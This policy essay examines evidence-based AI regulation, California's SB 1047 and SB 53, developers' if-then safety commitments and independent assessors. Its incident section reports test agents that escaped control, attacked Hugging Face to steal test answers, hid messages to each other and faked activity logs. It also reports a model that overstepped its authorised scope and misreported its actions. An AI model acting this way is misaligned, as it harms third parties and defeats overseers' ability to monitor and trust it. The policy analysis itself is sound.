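- Developers would register their most advanced models and document each model's basic features and intended uses, the company's own risk assessment, an independent assessment, its plans for reducing risks, its monitoring after release, its security, its use of computing power and its shutdown procedures.
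- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and regulators would see everything. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

They then scored seven governments on the 15 goals as of February 2025.

| Government | Goals met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
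|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The scores measure which rules existed, not how much anyone learned from them. Britain met only one goal and comes last, but it met that goal with its AI Security Institute, which does some of the most useful testing in the world. Brazil was scored generously, since the bill it got credit for had passed only the Senate.

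Requiring companies to document risks matters because they often have a reason not to. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law requires a written risk assessment that a court can read, a company that ignored a known danger is easier to hold responsible, so it has a reason to take more care.

Critics say that process rules would burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. They add that if the information these rules produce later persuades a legislature to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work. The second reply is better than the first, because proving to an inspector that a company has kept a voluntary promise takes more work than keeping it, and a small company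 may have made no such promise. A process rule can also become a temporary ban if it stops a developer from releasing a model until an independent assessor has finished.

Still, the two sides agree on a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, and both essays favour legal protection for outside researchers, who could otherwise be sued for testing a company's safeguards. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action in the United States even on measures both sides support, so the dispute about evidence can't be the only thing holding regulation back.

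### California's two laws

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the news site Mission Local (2026), it would have required developers of the most advanced models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Eight of California's members of Congress objected that the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical.

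Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of AI. Lack of evidence was a weak objection to the bill's yearly audits, since they would have produced evidence, but the veto stopped them along with the rest of the bill.

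Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they do.

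Under California's AI transparency law, developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, including a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

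The public learns much less than the state does. CalMatters (2025) reported that people can't obtain the incident reports through public records requests, and that even legislators may get redacted versions. Winshell (2025) explained in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law protects as whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

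### The incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

The details of this event came out without a report under SB 53, though a disclosure law might be expected to reveal such events. A state official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local explains that the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as those that cause injury or death.

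| What people learned | How it came out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it, after Hugging Face had alerted the company |
| The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated, within limits that OpenAI requested |
| Agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
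| OpenAI had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 cases public | OpenAI told investigators, according to a lawsuit by the state |

The last figure comes from Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and no court has examined it yet. If it is right, a public investigation found about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed.

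A lower threshold would solve only part of the problem, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. A reporting rule therefore also depends on how well developers monitor their own tests.

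A narrow rule can also give false reassurance. Suppose a reporting rule would catch only one in five real dangers and never raise a false alarm. If no reports arrive, someone who started with a 0.2 probability of danger should lower it only to about 0.17. A legislator who took the lack of reports as proof of safety would be making a serious mistake.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets, and Khanna said he would rather regulate AI at the federal level. The attack showed that a leading developer could lose control of its own models, though it caused nothing like the mass casualties that critics of SB 1047 had called hypothetical. Yearly audits might have exposed the weaknesses in the developer's testing sooner. OpenAI,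 which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

SB 53's results are harder to judge. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

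### Who has to respond

Collecting evidence is relatively cheap, but it is still a form of action, and it pays only if somebody uses the results. Suppose the fallible study in the two-world example is a reporting rule that costs 1, and the government will mitigate only after an alarm. Let ρ be the chance that it responds when an alarm comes. Its expected cost is then

21 − 8ρ

The expected loss under the rule is 21 − 8ρ, where ρ is the probability that an alarm leads to mitigation. The 21 is the expected loss from doing nothing, 20, plus 1 for the rule. The 8 is the probability of an alarm, 0.32, times the 25 saved by mitigating after one. The rule is better than doing nothing only if ρ is above one in eight. It is better than mitigating at once, which costs 19, only if ρ is above one in four, and that threshold would be higher if the response took years.

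By this measure California did respond in 2026, though SB 53 didn't oblige it to. The attorney general opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider independent inspectors inside AI companies, a kill switch and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The inspectors and the kill switch resemble parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

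The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California released on 18 November, go further. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the 2024 article calling for strong evidence before highly committal policies, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations.

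The case for acting now is stronger for wider incident reporting and independent testing than for a cap on self-improvement. Reporting and testing would produce evidence that California lacked in July. A cap is a substantive rule that could do harm if officials set it badly, so they would need to explain what evidence would justify imposing or lifting it.

None of this is law yet. California has set up a system for certifying independent organisations to check AI models, but officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria, more than two and a half years after the veto. Even with new powers, a regulator could receive an alarming report and do nothing. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to publish and explain its decision within a fixed time of every serious report.

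## Can a commitment made now be tied to evidence that comes later?

A company can make an alarming test result harder to ignore by announcing beforehand how it will respond. AI researchers call such a promise an "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguard it would require, then tests its models for it. If a model has the capability and the safeguard isn't ready, the developer holds the model back. The capability is a trigger, like those in London's flood plan, and the promise is meant to bring ρ, the chance that an alarm leads to action, close to 1.

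Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give that person more than, say, a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably denies such help to a determined user. It must also keep the model's weights safe from terrorists. A developer that can't do both should not even store the model, which probably means pausing its work when early warning signs appear.

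Testing for this capability is difficult. Researchers can give novices a harmless version of the task, or have a human expert play a future model to learn where novices most need advice. But most testers in 2024 relied on quick questions about chemistry and biology. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

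### Why opponents might agree

Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who expect a dangerous capability soon would also expect real safeguards soon, and those who think it will never appear would expect the commitments to require little more than testing.

We can check this with the two-world example. Suppose one person puts the probability of danger at 0.02 and another at 0.6. They consider committing to mitigate only if a test raises an alarm. The test costs 1 and gives its result before any harm occurs.

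| Expected cost | Do nothing | Mitigate at once | Commitment, test always right | Commitment, test right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who starts at 0.02 | 2 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Person who starts at 0.6 | 60 | 27 | 22 | 31 |

Both people prefer the commitment to their own favourite policy if the test is perfect. With the fallible test, each prefers her own policy to the commitment, but still prefers the commitment to the other person's policy. A mediocre test can therefore support a compromise, though either person will be tempted to abandon it once she has the power to.

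### How company promises have changed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this kind by 2024. OpenAI allowed itself to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but left itself free to decide case by case which safeguards to apply. Anthropic made a broader public commitment, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards in place.

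The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, although it could not show that the models had definitely crossed its threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, dropping what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described as a "binary trigger" for stopping training. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped and that no company could put some of the safeguards in place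 alone, citing a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these unconditional plans include keeping at least the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model for safety in only two situations. Either it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk better than Anthropic has. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

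In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The objection is serious because a commitment is useful only if other people can plan around it. Anthropic replies that the old promise might have become impossible to keep. That is a reason to promise less from the start, but it does little for people who had already relied on the promise.

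### Anthropic crosses a threshold by forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company would reach it if it could "observe or expect" its models improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic would also reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

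In August, Anthropic's Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

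On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

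Anthropic made this decision itself. Under its policy, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy and shares the final say on risk assessments with the chief executive.

Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any work. It called for measures that Anthropic had already planned:

- keeping records of all critical AI development, and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
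- researching much stronger security and testing its models' alignment systematically
- publishing its findings for outside review.

The promises to delay apply only to a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic doubted that Mythos 5.2 had crossed it, so the company's November announcement didn't clearly trigger those promises. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check, and the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included its predictions for future models.

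### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI's decision on whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra depended on tests of the finished model. The company had expected to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

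*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of whether it properly reported what it had done. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained the decision publicly, but the company was again judging its own product. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

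This was closer to an if-then commitment working as intended, since the company cancelled a launch because of a bad result, despite the commercial cost. That cost was limited because a replacement was ready within about two months. A harder test would be a result that forced the company to wait a year while competitors moved ahead. Also, a developer that compares each model only with the last may accept one that is no worse than an unsafe predecessor.

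### When the warning comes too late

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and a test gives 4 months' warning before a model becomes dangerous. The developer must start building 8 months before the test triggers the commitment. If it waits for the trigger, it will have to either stop development for 8 months or go 8 months without the safeguard.

Starting on the safeguard early wastes money if the test raises no alarm. A developer who spends evenly over the year will have spent two-thirds of the money when the result arrives after 8 months. In the two-world example, where the danger has a 0.2 probability, testing while starting early would cost 19.8, slightly more than the 19 for building the safeguard without any test. If the first 8 months needed only a fifth of the money, it would cost 15. Developers therefore gain most from starting early on work that is slow but cheap, such as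 design and recruitment.

They can also set the trigger well below the dangerous level. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). How much warning a buffer gives depends on how fast models improve. In the example Anthropic uses to define its threshold, normal progress is a ninefold increase a year, and doubled progress is an 81-fold increase.

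| Growth in effective compute | Time to cross a sixfold buffer | When to start a 12-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times a year | 9.8 months | 2.2 months before the trigger |
| 81 times a year | 4.9 months | 7.1 months before the trigger |

A margin that was nearly adequate at the normal pace would be far too small after the acceleration Anthropic now expects. The company dropped its fixed margin in 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to show how large it should be. That uncertainty is a better argument for a large margin than for none, although a large margin will cause more false alarms.

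Anthropic has prepared some safeguards in advance. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early and about a month before it announced that it had met the research threshold. Other work is less advanced, such as the company's proposals for policies on the pace of AI development, which are not due until 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Nobody can set a start date for a safeguard that experts don't yet know how to build.

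### When the threshold is vague, or moves

A developer can technically keep its promise by deciding that a model falls just short of the threshold, or by changing the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. It revised its threshold for AI research in 2025 and twice more in 2026. The latest revision excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. This revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold.

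*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had made their commitments several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI models ever behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done such things or come close.

Never changing a threshold would prevent developers from getting used to each new danger, but it would also bind them to old mistakes. If researchers learn that an ability is less dangerous than they thought, developers should change the threshold. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to the policy and publishes a record of them, which makes it harder to weaken the policy unnoticed. A developer could also keep reporting results against the old threshold for a year after each change, so that readers could see whether the change had affected any decision.

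### When rivals have made no promise

A company may also refuse to fall behind its competitors. One Anthropic executive said it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for this problem. A company could stop following its commitments if it found that someone who did not follow them was close to building more capable models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's rule, which is newer, the company promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. If nobody knows what the rivals are doing, the company is still bound under Karnofsky's clause but is free to continue under Anthropic's rule.

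If-then commitments would not cover every danger, even if everyone made them. Karnofsky thought they suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, for which governments may do better to watch for problems and respond.

### Who checks

Outside assessors can check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and could give companies evidence that their competitors are keeping their promises. METR has already disagreed with a company publicly, writing in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

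Assessors gained more access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now works inside both companies, so it is well placed to notice if one falls behind the other on safety.

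None of these agreements gives an assessor the power to stop a release. They make it more likely that the public will learn of a broken promise, which may be enough to deter a company that cares about its reputation.

The American government has added deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary and cover only American companies. An auditor could help these six trust one another's promises, but would learn nothing about a Chinese developer a few months behind them.
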